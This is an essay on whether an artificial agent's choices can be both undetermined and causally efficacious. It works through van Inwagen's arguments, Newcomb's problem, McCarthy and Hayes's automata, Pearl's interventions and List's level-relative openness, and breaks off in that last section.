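# Whether an artificial agent's choices can be modelled as both undetermined and causally responsible for outcomes

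## What the question asks and why it is hard

An artificial agent is a system, usually a computer program, that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. Many artificial agents act by comparing options. A simple chess program, for example, might compare two legal moves by working out roughly what would follow from each, scoring them and playing the one with the higher score. Suppose the program is deterministic, so that given the same position and the same memory contents, it always computes the same scores and plays the same move. The program compared two moves, but its code, its memory and the position allowed only one. In what sense could it have played the other?

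If a game-playing program wins, people will say that it won because of the move it chose. But if its code, its memory and the position already fixed the move, it isn't obvious what the choosing contributed. Philosophers discussing free will have long asked whether one model can treat a person's choice as both open and making a difference to what happens. The same question arises for programs, with the complication that anyone who has the code can run it again and see the same choice.

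### Open in what sense?

A choice point is a place in a model where an agent has two or more options and will take one. An option is an action the model counts as available to the agent at that point. A model can therefore contain a choice point even if only one of the options is actually possible. For example, a diagram of a chess game can show two moves branching from a position even when the computer about to play will certainly play the first.

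Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens later. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen (2009), in *The Powers of Rational Beings*, pictures time as a road that sometimes forks if determinism is false, so that several futures connect with the present. If determinism is true, the extra branches stop just short of the road, and a traveller could cross the gap only by a miracle, a violation of the laws. He also imagines rolling the universe back to its exact state at noon on 11 March 1893 and letting it go forward again. Under determinism, the same history follows every time. This is a claim about the whole world, so it is much stronger than the claim that some program is deterministic. Physicists usually take quantum mechanics to show that the world is not deterministic, as van Inwagen notes, while digital computers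 behave deterministically for all practical purposes.

"Undetermined" can mean at least three things. A choice is physically undetermined when the earlier state of the world and the laws of nature do not fix it. It is undetermined in a model when nothing the model represents fixes it, even if something in the world does. It is undetermined for the agent when what the agent knows or has worked out does not settle it. A choice can easily be undetermined in one of these senses and determined in another. When a chess program is still calculating the scores of two moves, its choice is undetermined for the agent, though the state of the machine already fixes it for all practical purposes. The choice is also undetermined in an opponent's model that includes both moves but nothing that selects between them. If the computer used radioactive decay to break ties between equal scores, a tie-breaking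 move would be physically undetermined, but it would be determined in a model that has a variable for the decay and a rule leading from the decay to the move.

The other half of the question depends on a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. A choice is efficacious when a different choice would have led to a different outcome. If the program won with a knight move and would have lost with the bishop move, its choice was efficacious with respect to winning; if it would have won either way, it was not. By this definition, a choice can be efficacious even in a fully deterministic world. But it is unclear how to evaluate the counterfactual when only one move was physically possible. Imagining the bishop move may also mean imagining different code, a different past, or a small breach of the laws of nature. Which of these we imagine hardly matters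 for most games of chess, but it matters a good deal once somebody has predicted the move.

### The agency dilemma

The agency dilemma is an argument that nobody can rightly credit an event to an agent. One example of something an agent supposedly did is a chess program's knight move. Given the situation just beforehand, either the knight move was the only thing that could happen next, or it was not. If it was, the move was settled long before the program existed, and the program merely passed it along, as a gear passes along the motion of a clock. If it was not, nothing beforehand settled that the knight would move, so the move looks like a matter of chance, and therefore not the program's doing. The argument does not depend on assumptions about consciousness, morality or acting for reasons, so it applies to animals and robots as much as to people.

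Van Inwagen's consequence argument supports the deterministic half. He calls a fact untouchable if no human being can do anything about it or ever could have, whatever they knew and however lucky they were. The facts that 317 is a prime number and that there were once dinosaurs are untouchable. The fact that a document is locked in a safe is not, because someone could get it out with a lucky guess at the combination. He then proposes that if it is untouchable that p, and untouchable that if p then q, then it is untouchable that q. This principle is hard to deny, because it is hard to see how anyone could do anything about the inevitable consequence of something no one can do anything about.

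Now suppose determinism is true. The state of the world ten million years ago is untouchable. The laws of nature, which nobody can do anything about either, entail that this state leads to van Inwagen writing his book. So it is untouchable that he writes the book. The argument doesn't depend on this example, and the knight move would serve as well. Replacing "no human being" with "no agent" also seems to change nothing.

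*How to Make Beta Better* gives the argument in symbols. Let N p mean that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, a choice about whether p. Let p₀ describe the world in the remote past, let l state the laws, and let p be any truth at all. Determinism makes it necessary that p₀ and l together imply p, and nobody has a choice about what is necessary. Then:

1. N (p₀ → (l → p)), from determinism
2. N p₀, because nobody has a choice about the remote past
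3. N (l → p), from 1 and 2
4. N l, because nobody has a choice about the laws
5. N p, from 3 and 4

Steps 3 and 5 rest on the principle about untouchable facts, called rule beta in this notation. Critics have focused on this rule, and van Inwagen had to revise his reading of N because of a counterexample.

Van Inwagen argued in the 1970s, in *The Incompatibility of Free Will and Determinism*, that free will and determinism are incompatible. In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) argues for the same conclusion without using the inference rule beta. He considers all the possible worlds (complete ways for things to be) that might be actual if somebody did something that person is able to do. He assumes that every such world has the same laws as the actual world and shares at least one momentary state with it. He defines a deterministic world as one that no other world matches in both respects.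 If the actual world is deterministic, therefore, it is the only such world, and nobody who is deciding between two incompatible actions is able to perform each of them. The logic is not in much doubt, but van Inwagen concedes that the two assumptions are substantive metaphysical theses, and he does not expect to convert people who reject them. A compatibilist, who holds that free will and determinism can both be true, has to reject at least one of these assumptions.

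On the simplest compatibilist proposal, a future is open to an agent if it would come about given that the agent chose it. Leaving is not open to a prisoner in a locked cell, since he would fail to leave even if he chose to. The bishop move was open to the chess program, since the program would have played it if it had chosen it. The proposal does draw a practical distinction between a working program and one with a broken connection to the board. But under determinism, the past and the laws of nature had already ruled out the choice of the bishop move, along with everything that would have led to it. Van Inwagen, who describes the proposal as an illustration, expects that present-day compatibilists would also find it defective.

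Giving up determinism does not obviously help. Van Inwagen imagines Jane agonising over whether to confess a lie. A pulse of current in her brain is coming to a fork. If it goes left she will confess, if it goes right she will stay silent, and nothing in the state of her brain or the laws of physics fixes which. It is very hard to see how it could be up to Jane which way the pulse goes. If it goes left, that just happens, and if she did something to make it go left, its going left would no longer be undetermined. Some philosophers answer that Jane herself, rather than any event inside her, can cause the pulse to go one way or the other. Van Inwagen says that he does not understand this kind of causation and that appealing to it explains a mystery by a mystery.

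His replay argument, which Lara Buchak sets out in *Free Acts and Chance*, puts the same worry in terms of probability. Alice is deciding whether to lie, her choice is physically undetermined, and she lies. Suppose God now repeatedly resets the universe to the moment before the choice and lets events unfold. In some replays Alice lies and in others she tells the truth. Say she has lied 35 times after 100 replays, 326 times after 1,000 and 3,076 times after 10,000. Observers would conclude that the proportion was settling at about 30%. That means there was a 30% chance of her lying on any given occasion, including the actual one, so her lie looks like the result of tossing a biased coin. The argument doesn't depend on any particular account of how Alice chooses, so it applies to any undetermined choice.

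Buchak rejects the argument because the proportion of lies must settle down only if Alice's lying has a definite probability to begin with, which is what the argument was supposed to show. She seems right, but her reply may not help much with an artificial agent, since an engineer who attaches a random device to a program normally knows the probabilities of its outputs. Her reply also doesn't address the worry about Jane, which did not depend on a definite probability. Defenders of undetermined agency can instead deny that a definite probability makes an act any less the agent's own. This is more plausible when the chance process runs through the agent's own memory.

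The sceptic combines the two halves of the dilemma and concludes that no model can secure both openness and control. If a model has one possible continuation, the choice is not open, and if it has several, whatever selects among them is not the agent. Van Inwagen takes seriously the possibility that free will is impossible for the corresponding reason, though he cannot help believing that his own options are open. As a claim about models, the sceptic's conclusion does not follow, because the dilemma concerns what is physically determined, and a choice that physics determines may still be undetermined in a model or for an agent. It is much less clear whether that kind of openness is worth having.

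An agent has to make decisions before this question is answered. Van Inwagen describes someone in a room with one door who hears a click that may have been the lock. This person can still try to decide whether to get up and test the door, but he thinks they cannot try to decide whether to leave, because that would require believing that leaving is possible. A program may not need such beliefs, but if it chooses by comparing options, it needs some representation of each one, including those it will reject.

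### Tables, trees and two rules

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, has two standard ways to represent a choice, the decision table and the decision tree. A table has a row for each option, a column for each state of the world that affects the result, and in each cell the outcome of taking that option in that state. A tree shows the same information in chronological order. It branches at choice points, where the agent will take one option, and at chance points. Normally, only the branches at chance points have probabilities. The choice is undetermined in both models because neither includes the rule that picks an option.

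The probability of a state can depend on which option the agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so is not worth doing. He ignores the fact that studying makes passing more likely. One way to avoid this mistake is to draw the decision table with states that are independent of the options, which the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* requires of an adequate table. Another is to let the probability of each state vary with the option. But it can vary in two ways, and the two main theories disagree about which one counts.

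Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that an agent should weigh an option by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent takes it. For an option A and states S₁, S₂ and so on, the expected utility is

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Sᵢ | A) × U(A & Sᵢ)

Here U measures how good an outcome is, and P is the agent's credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability. P(Sᵢ | A) is the credence in the state Sᵢ conditional on the act A, that is, P(Sᵢ & A) divided by P(A). This ratio is undefined when P(A) is zero, so on this definition an agent that assigns zero probability to taking an option cannot evaluate that option.

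Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that an agent should weigh an option by what it would bring about. The motive for it is that evidence and influence can come apart. Someone who tosses a coin of unknown bias and gets heads has evidence that the next toss will be heads too, but the first toss does nothing to the second. Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1972 that the formula should use the probability of a counterfactual, and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea in 1978:

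EU(A) = Σᵢ P(A > Sᵢ) × U(A & Sᵢ)

where A > Sᵢ means that if the agent were to do A, then Sᵢ would obtain. Such conditionals are awkward when chance is involved, since it may be neither true nor false that a coin would land heads if someone tossed it. David Lewis's version of 1981 avoids them:

EU(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × U(A & Kᵢ)

Each Kᵢ is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on what the agent does now. The credence in each hypothesis is the same for every option.

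### Newcomb's problem

For the student the two theories agree. The standard case in which they disagree is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Newcomb's Problem* (2019) use a version in which the predictor is 99% accurate.

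| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. Under EDT the credence in each prediction follows the act:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An agent who follows EDT therefore takes one box. With these payoffs, it would do so whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

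Under causal decision theory (CDT), the agent's choice cannot affect the prediction, which has already been made. Let q be the agent's credence that the million is in the box. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q. Taking both is worth $1,001,000 × q + $1,000 × (1 − q) = $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever q is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection is that people who take one box end up richer, and causal decision theorists reply that the set-up rewards irrationality.

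The MIT OpenCourseWare notes ask whether the predictor in Newcomb's problem could exist. For a deterministic program it easily could, since it would need only a copy of the code and the same input. Suppose such a program took one box and found the million. A causal decision theorist says the million would still have been there if the program had taken both boxes, because the box was already full. But for the program to take both, something would have to have been different beforehand. If that was the code, the predictor's copy would have differed too, and the box would have been empty. Causal decision theory faces the same difficulty with bets about one's own determined act, where the past and the laws of nature take the place of the predictor.

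Researchers trying to answer the sceptic model choice in five main ways. Some use causal models, in which they set the act from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes, and trace what follows. Others use models with several levels of description, in which an agent can have more than one possible action even where the underlying physics allows only one. In a third group of models, a choice is open because the agent does not yet know what it will do, so a deterministic program has a choice until it has worked out its action. In branching-time models, the world itself has forks that lead to different histories, or complete possible courses of events. Finally, some designers build chance steps into an artificial agent's own memory and argue that an undetermined act can therefore still be the agent's.

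## Choice as a point where the model is cut

A program that picks an action by proving that it will achieve a goal has to consider several possible actions. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, thought that this gave the problem of free will an acute but concrete form. The program needs an exact sense of "can" that gives it alternatives without requiring it to deny that it is a deterministic machine. They treated the agent as one component of a larger system, cut the lines that carry its output, and asked what somebody feeding signals into the cut ends could make the system do.

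### Cutting the output lines

McCarthy and Hayes describe the world as a system of automata, simple machines that change state in discrete steps and send signals to one another along fixed lines. An automaton's current state and the signals it receives determine its next state. If the system receives no outside input, the starting states of its automata determine everything it does.

Let p be one of the automata in such a system S, and let s be the situation S is in. Replacing every line coming out of p with an outside input gives a new system, Sₚ, with the same possible states as S. The expression can(p, π, s) means "p can bring about condition π in situation s". It is true if some sequence of signals on the new inputs would eventually put Sₚ into a state that satisfies π, even if p would never have sent those signals.

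Their example has three automata whose states are numbers. Automaton 1 sends signal s₁ to automaton 2, automaton 2 sends s₂ to automaton 1, and automaton 3 sends s₃ to automaton 2. The rules are:

- a₁(t+1) = a₁(t) + s₂(t)
- a₂(t+1) = a₂(t) + s₁(t) + 2s₃(t)
- a₃(t+1) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise a₃(t) + 1
- s₁(t) = 2 if a₁(t) = 0, otherwise 1
- s₂(t) = 1
- s₃(t) = 0 if a₃(t) = 0, otherwise 1

All three start in state 0, and the system then runs like this:

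| Time | a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | s₁ | s₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Automaton 2 jumps from 0 to 2 and keeps rising, so it is never in state 1. If we cut automaton 1's output line and feed in a 1 at time 0 in place of the 2 it would have sent, automaton 2 goes to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, though it never will. Automaton 3 can't do this, because if we cut its line instead, automaton 1 still sends its 2 at time 0. Automaton 2 then goes to 2 or 4, depending on whether we feed in a 0 or a 1, and only rises after that. By the same definition, automaton 2 can't put itself in state 1 either, because its only output goes to automaton 1, whose starting state already fixes the first signal it sends back.

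The cut also lets McCarthy and Hayes define causing. An automaton caused a condition if changing its output would have prevented the condition. Automaton 1 caused automaton 2 to be in state 2 at time 1, because a different signal from automaton 1 would have put automaton 2 in state 1. This definition is very nearly the earlier definition of efficacy, and it is broad. Automaton 3 stays at 0 forever, but a signal of 1 from it would have put automaton 2 in state 4, so its failure to send that signal also counts as a cause.

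Someone persuaded by van Inwagen's consequence argument will say that S₁ is a different machine. In S, the starting states and the rules determine that automaton 2 is never in state 1, and nothing that happens in S₁ changes that. McCarthy and Hayes don't dispute this. They claim that their "can" is roughly the right one for an automaton to use internally when it decides by reasoning, and that it often matches what people mean by the word. That claim is about what deliberation requires, so it doesn't affect the consequence argument, which is about facts no one can change.

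If the system has inputs from outside, the definition can be read in two ways. On the strict reading, p can achieve a goal only if one fixed sequence of outputs would achieve it whatever the outside inputs are. The looser reading lets the outputs depend on what p receives, so p can achieve the goal if some automaton put in its place would. For example, no fixed heating timetable will keep a room at 20 degrees in all weather, but a good thermostat will. McCarthy and Hayes did not know which reading was preferable. On both readings, what a component can do depends on its place in the system and not on its own character.

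### Where to make the cut

McCarthy and Hayes admit that this is counter-intuitive, and they try to fix it by moving the cut inwards. If the cut between a person and the world is at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If the cut is where nerve signals reach the muscles, he can't, because his muscles are too weak, but he can still ride a unicycle he has never practised on. They then imagine an organ of will, which makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain. With the cut there, he can't dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it. Even this doesn't capture the sense in which someone "cannot" leave without saying goodbye because it would upset a child. If we kept narrowing the notion of "can", we would end with a useless one, on which a person can do only what he actually does.

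The same thing happens with the chess program. If we cut at its output, a feeble program can presumably beat a very strong deterministic one, since some sequence of legal moves would win. If we cut further in, at the number of positions the program decides to examine, it probably can't. McCarthy and Hayes think that no single notion of "can" is best and that each is useful in some cases. They seem right, but then "the program could have won" is neither true nor false until somebody specifies where to cut.

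A deeper worry is that the division into components may be arbitrary. In one thought experiment, two Martians watch a meeting. One sees several people, while the other sees two objects, one made of all the heads and the other of all the bodies, and so reaches different conclusions about what each component can do. The first Martian can point out that each head interacts far more closely with its own body than with the other heads, and that after the meeting the heads will stop interacting with each other but continue interacting with their bodies.

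McCarthy and Hayes use a counting argument to conclude that our usual division of the world into people and things has an objective and usually preferred status. The states of a machine with k states can be written into the cells of a grid with at least k rows and at least k columns. If the rows are the states of one component and the columns are the states of another, each way of filling in the grid is a way of dividing the machine in two. In general, the components must exchange a great many different signals. Only a few machines can be divided so that few signals pass between the parts, and a machine that has one such division is very unlikely to have a second that is really different.

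This looks like a good reply to the second Martian. It is less helpful for deciding where to cut inside an agent, because the joints, the nerves and the organ of will all lie along one natural division, and each is a fairly narrow channel. A program also has several such channels.

### A comparison inside a deterministic process

The definition of "can" applies to anything with an output, including automaton 3, which makes no comparisons. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, McCarthy (2005) later described what a component must do to count as choosing. He splits the mechanism that produces an action into two parts. The first works out the possible actions and their consequences, and the second decides which consequence is preferable and acts on it. Both parts are deterministic, but the theory that the first part uses is not, since it gives the consequences of several actions without specifying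 which action will occur.

He writes this in the situation calculus, a logical language for reasoning about action. The expression Result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows if action a happens in situation s. Greedy John is in situation S0 and has two actions available:

- Result(A1, S0) = S1, and John's wealth in S1 is $2 million
- Result(A2, S0) = S2, and John's wealth in S2 is $1 million
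- John prefers any situation in which he is richer

So far nothing determines what John does. McCarthy then adds a rule that an agent performs whichever action leads to the situation it prefers, so A1 occurs. The statement about A2 is still there and still true, because it specifies only what A2 would lead to, not whether A2 happens. It also leaves out what would have made John do A2, so it works like a signal fed into a cut line.

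Chess programs have free will in this sense, but a frog that flicks its tongue at a fly probably doesn't. McCarthy doubted that even apes compare consequences, and proposed an experiment to test this. An ape pushes a lever left or right, and a prize then bounces off six baffles towards the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 possible settings. If the ape learned on 32 of them and then handled the other 32 without further trial and error, it would be reasonable to conclude that the ape was predicting where the prize would go.

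The criterion concerns structure, so two programs can behave identically and differ in whether they meet it. A noughts-and-crosses program that looks every position up in a table doesn't have simple deterministic free will, while one that works out the same moves by comparing them does. But their moves affect the outcome equally, since either program would lose if its winning move were swapped for a losing one. McCarthy therefore adds an account of choosing, while the account of making a difference still comes from the cut. He allows readers whose philosophy forbids calling this real free will to call it imitation free will.

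### Setting a variable

The computer scientist Judea Pearl made the cut into a general method for causal reasoning. A causal model has variables, arrows running from causes to effects, and for each variable the probability of its values given its parents, the variables with arrows pointing directly at it. An exogenous variable has no parents in the model, so the model doesn't explain its value. If xⱼ is a value of variable Xⱼ and paⱼ gives the values of its parents, the probability of a complete set of values is

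P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Πⱼ P(xⱼ | paⱼ)

An intervention sets a variable from outside the model, which removes the influence of its usual causes. Pearl writes do(Xᵢ = x) for setting Xᵢ to x. To calculate what follows, as *Pearls of Causality #10* (2021) explains, we take the product above and leave out the factor for the variable we have set:

P(x₁, …, xₙ | do(Xᵢ = x)) = Πⱼ≠ᵢ P(xⱼ | paⱼ) when xᵢ = x, and 0 otherwise

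This is the truncated factorisation. Every other mechanism stays as it was. In the model's diagram, the operation erases the arrows that point into Xᵢ and leaves those that start from it.

Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, uses these probabilities for decisions. A rational agent maximises

EU(x) = Σᵧ Pₓ(y) × U(y)

where Pₓ(y) is the probability that outcome y would follow if the agent performed do(X = x). If the agent used the ordinary conditional probability P(y | x) instead, it would treat bad signs as bad effects. Patients would stay away from the doctor to make it less likely that they were seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms.

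In his lecture slides *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl draws the same act twice, with an incoming arrow when it is a compelled reaction that somebody could explain and without one when it is a free decision. He advises agents not to use the evidence an act gives about the motives behind it when deciding whether to perform it. *Decision theory*, an essay on how Pearl's method makes sense of "could" and "would", also describes agents that cut the model at their own internal circuitry instead of at the act, which becomes important once somebody can copy the agent's program.

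### Newcomb's problem as a graph

Newcomb's problem is the obvious test. Let C be the agent's disposition to take one box or two, B what the agent takes, P the prediction and O the amount of money it ends up with. The disposition causes both the act and the prediction, so there are arrows from C to B and from C to P. The money depends on both, so there are arrows from B to O and from P to O. No arrow connects B and P. The model factorises as

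P(c, b, p, o) = P(c) × P(b | c) × P(p | c) × P(o | b, p)

Suppose that the two dispositions are equally likely, that the disposition determines the act, and that the predictor reads the disposition correctly 99% of the time. Then the credence that the opaque box is full is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. An agent that conditions on taking one box raises this to 0.99, because the act reveals the disposition and the prediction usually matches the disposition. The expected values are then the same as in evidential decision theory, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

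Now cut the arrow into B. The factor P(b | c) drops out, which leaves P(c) × P(p | c) × P(o | b, p). The act no longer reveals anything about the disposition, so the credence in a full box stays at 0.5 whichever option the agent sets:

- do(one box): 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000
- do(both boxes): 0.5 × $1,001,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $501,000

In the cut model, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, as causal decision theory requires. But in that model, agents disposed to take one box take both whenever we set B that way, which they never do in the original model. The predictor's accuracy also falls from 99% to 50%. A one-boxer can fairly ask why a calculation about a much less accurate predictor should guide an agent who faces the original one.

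### Whether deciding is an intervention

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argued that much of the debate over problems like Newcomb's was misplaced. They add an intervention variable, I, as an extra cause of the act, B, and give I no causes of its own in the model. Causal and evidential decision theorists can then use the same formula, which weighs outcomes by their probability conditional on what the agent does, but they condition on different events. Causal theorists treat deciding as an intervention and condition on I, while evidential theorists treat it as an ordinary event with ordinary causes and condition on B. If this is right, the dispute over Newcomb's problem is about what happens when an agent decides rather than about what is rational.

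Conditioning on I gives the causal theorist's answer because of the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, roughly, two variables are probabilistically independent unless one causes the other, they share a cause, or the agent already has information about one of their common effects. Nothing in the model causes I, and I affects only the act and its effects, so intervening to take one box is no evidence about what is in the box.

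Stern (2019), in *Decision and Intervention*, points out that Glymour and Meek take no stand on whether agents should represent themselves as intervening. In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern says that this can be unreasonable in Newcomb's problem, because it amounts to believing that the predictor can't predict the agent's choice, and the agent has no reason to think itself an exception. He then suggests that the two-boxer can reply that a choice is genuine only if it is causally autonomous of the other factors under consideration, and that the norms of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, the agent should set aside the possibilities in which it isn't intervening and choose for its "intervening self".

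This view defines a free choice as an exogenous one. The definition is coherent, but it has an odd consequence for a program that knows how it works. Such a program can be sure that its own code causes its act and that the predictor has read the code. It should therefore be nearly certain that it isn't making a genuine choice in Newcomb's problem, yet it is supposed to plan for the case in which it is. A one-boxer would say that the program should plan for the case it is almost certainly in.

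Glymour and Meek's recipe also fails when the agent has information about the effects of its choice. Stern imagines a pregnant woman who learns from an oracle that her baby will be underweight. Smoking during pregnancy can cause this, and so can a genetic condition with a much worse outlook. If she takes up smoking, that would explain the low weight and make the genetic condition less likely, so smoking scores higher on the formula even though it can't change the baby's genes. Cutting the arrows into her act doesn't remove this correlation, because it runs through an effect of the act.

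*Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (Hitchcock, 2015) extended the interventionist approach to such "exotic" decisions, including ones that involve crystal balls and time travellers. For the same kind of case, Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* proposes that the agent should update on an intervention that brings about the evidence, rather than on the evidence itself. The woman would then reason as though something independent of her choice had made the baby underweight, so the argument for smoking would fail.

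### Genuine choices without interventions

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz goes further in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, arguing that decision theory can do without the cut. An intervention in the technical sense needs a cause of the act that is independent of the act's other causes. Suppose the disposition C completely determines what the agent takes, and the predictor sometimes errs only because its information about C is imperfect. Then the act has no independent cause, so no intervention is possible, but the agent still has a decision to make. Schwarz says that almost nobody thinks robots have a freedom that escapes causal determination, but robots face decisions, and many people study decision theory to program them.

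Adding an independent cause can make things worse. If random electromagnetic fluctuations in the agent's muscles sometimes make its hand take one box, they meet the technical definition of an intervention because they break the link between disposition and act. But the agent doesn't control them, and it would be strange to evaluate taking one box by supposing that its arm had twitched.

Schwarz raises another objection, which he credits to Stern, about an agent that is unsure which of two causal models is true. In both models, intervening to take an option is independent of a good outcome. The intervention and the outcome each have a probability of 0.9 in the first model and 0.1 in the second. The agent divides its credence equally between the models, so its credence in the good outcome is 0.5. If it conditions on intervening, its credence in the first model rises to 0.9, and its credence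 in the good outcome rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The agent will then take the option because of a correlation it knows is spurious.

Stern's repair is to require every candidate model to give the intervention the same probability, so that intervening carries no evidence about which model is true. One way to guarantee this is to count a choice as genuine only if all its options are equally probable beforehand, with a probability of 0.5 each if there are two. Stern doesn't insist that this condition is correct, but he says that if it turned out to be naive, that would be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory's recommendations. The condition isn't promising as an account of artificial agents. If any program makes choices, a good chess program makes one when it can either mate in one move or lose its queen, yet its programmer knows beforehand that it will mate.

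Schwarz prefers to return to Lewis's formula, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. Newcomb's problem has two such models, one in which the prediction was certainly one box and one in which it was certainly two. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the formula again gives $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing, without removing the arrow into the act.

I think Schwarz's objection succeeds against Glymour and Meek, who need an event to condition on.

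This objection does less damage to Pearl's do-operator, which can be read as an instruction to delete a factor from a product and requires no event in the world that does the deleting. (The distinction between intervening and conditioning is disputed. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, holds that probabilities after an intervention are a kind of conditional probability.) McCarthy and Hayes's definition avoids the objection for the same reason, since automaton 1 can have the ability to put automaton 2 in state 1 even if nobody is there with a signal generator.

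Schwarz's own proposal may also keep more of the cut than it seems to. He regards the contents of the box as already settled when the agent decides, so each hypothesis can treat the prediction as certain. But the agent's disposition is also settled by then. If a hypothesis also included a disposition that determined the act, one option would have probability zero and its expected value would be undefined. So the hypotheses have to fix the prediction while leaving its cause open. Because the agent's credence in each hypothesis is the same whichever act it considers, its act gives it no evidence about the box, which is what erasing the arrow was meant to achieve.

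### Acting without standing outside

Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, agrees that actions are not generally interventions, and gives a much more ordinary example than Newcomb's. A parent is deciding whether to pay for an expensive school. Household wealth affects both the choice of school and, by other routes, the child's examination results. The choice is correlated with another cause of the results, so it is not an intervention. Papineau thinks this is the normal situation. If choices were interventions, researchers could infer the effects of actions directly from the correlations between past choices and results, without having to worry about spurious ones.

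He says the parent needs to know the average effect of the school. To find it, the parent can compare children at expensive and ordinary schools within each level of wealth, then average the differences, weighting each level by its probability. Suppose that half of families are rich, and that 90% of rich families and 10% of poor ones choose the expensive school. Among the rich, 80% of children pass at the expensive school and 75% at the ordinary one. Among the poor, the figures are 50% and 45%. Overall, 77% of children at expensive schools pass and only 48% of the others, a gap of 29 percentage points, but the average effect of the school is 5 points. Cutting the arrow from wealth to school would also give 5 points, but the parent can calculate this without pretending that wealth had no influence on the decision.

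Papineau uses this against philosophers who try to explain causation in terms of action. James Woodward, for example, holds roughly that one thing causes another if the two would be correlated when an intervention produced the first. Papineau thinks "intervention" is only a technical way of saying that we should hold the other causes of the result fixed, so he treats causation as more basic and defines rational action in terms of it. He adds that indeterminism makes no practical difference to a rational agent, because the agent weighs its options by the same number, the average effect of each action, whether or not the world is deterministic. That number is the probability that the action will be decisive for the result if the world is deterministic, and the average amount by which the action changes the chance of the result if it is not.

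The averaging fails if the background cause completely determines the choice. If no poor family ever chose the expensive school, there would be no pass rate for poor children there, and the parent would have to estimate it from knowledge of how schools produce results. A deterministic program in a fixed state always has this problem, because it makes the same move every time and so has no record of what follows from any other move in that state. It needs rules that specify what would follow, like the ones McCarthy and Hayes wrote for automaton 2, which cover every signal, whether or not automaton 1 ever sends it.

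### Open relative to a model

With such rules, it is simple to test whether an act affects the outcome. The modeller sets the act one way and then the other, leaves the remaining mechanisms unchanged, and checks whether the outcome changes.

This openness is weaker, since an exogenous act need only be undetermined in the model. If a variable for the program's code is added, with an arrow into the act, the act is no longer exogenous, although the machine hasn't changed. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has argued that a model an agent uses for deciding should never include causes of the act being decided on, which would make this kind of openness a permanent feature of deliberation. But a model of the entire universe couldn't have this openness, because there would be nobody outside it to set a variable. Pearl accepts that interventions, and causality with them, would disappear from such a model.

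Pearl calls free will an illusion that software produces, and asks what the illusion is useful for and whether the distortion it brings is harmless. His own framework suggests a partial answer to the second question: erasing the arrows into an act changes no prediction about the outcome if the causes of the act affect the outcome only through the act. In an ordinary game of chess, a program's code affects who wins only through the moves it plays, so the program can treat its move as uncaused without changing its predictions. In Newcomb's problem, the code also affects the outcome through the predictor, and erasing the arrows changes the expected payoff of each option by nearly half a million dollars.

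## Choice as open at the level of the agent

In a causal model, an act is open because the model leaves out its causes, and it stops being open once somebody adds them. The philosopher Christian List thinks an agent's options don't depend on this omission. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise* (2012), he grants for the sake of argument that physics allows only one future, but holds that several actions can still be possible for an agent. On his view, what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the world, and physics is the wrong level for describing choices.

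### How grouping states produces a branch

For example, a delivery robot that runs a deterministic program might come to a fork in a path. Two complete states of its hardware, m₁ and m₂, both count as "at the fork". The robot has the same map, destination and estimated travel times in both states. The estimates for the two routes are equal, so the program breaks the tie by checking the last digit of its clock, which is even in m₁ and odd in m₂. As a result, m₁ always leads to m₃, in which the robot has gone left, and m₂ always leads to m₄, in which it has gone right.

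| Hardware now | Hardware next | Description now | Description next |
|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | m₃ | at the fork | gone left |
| m₂ | m₄ | at the fork | gone right |

Nothing branches in the hardware columns, since each state has one successor. In the description columns, "at the fork" has two.

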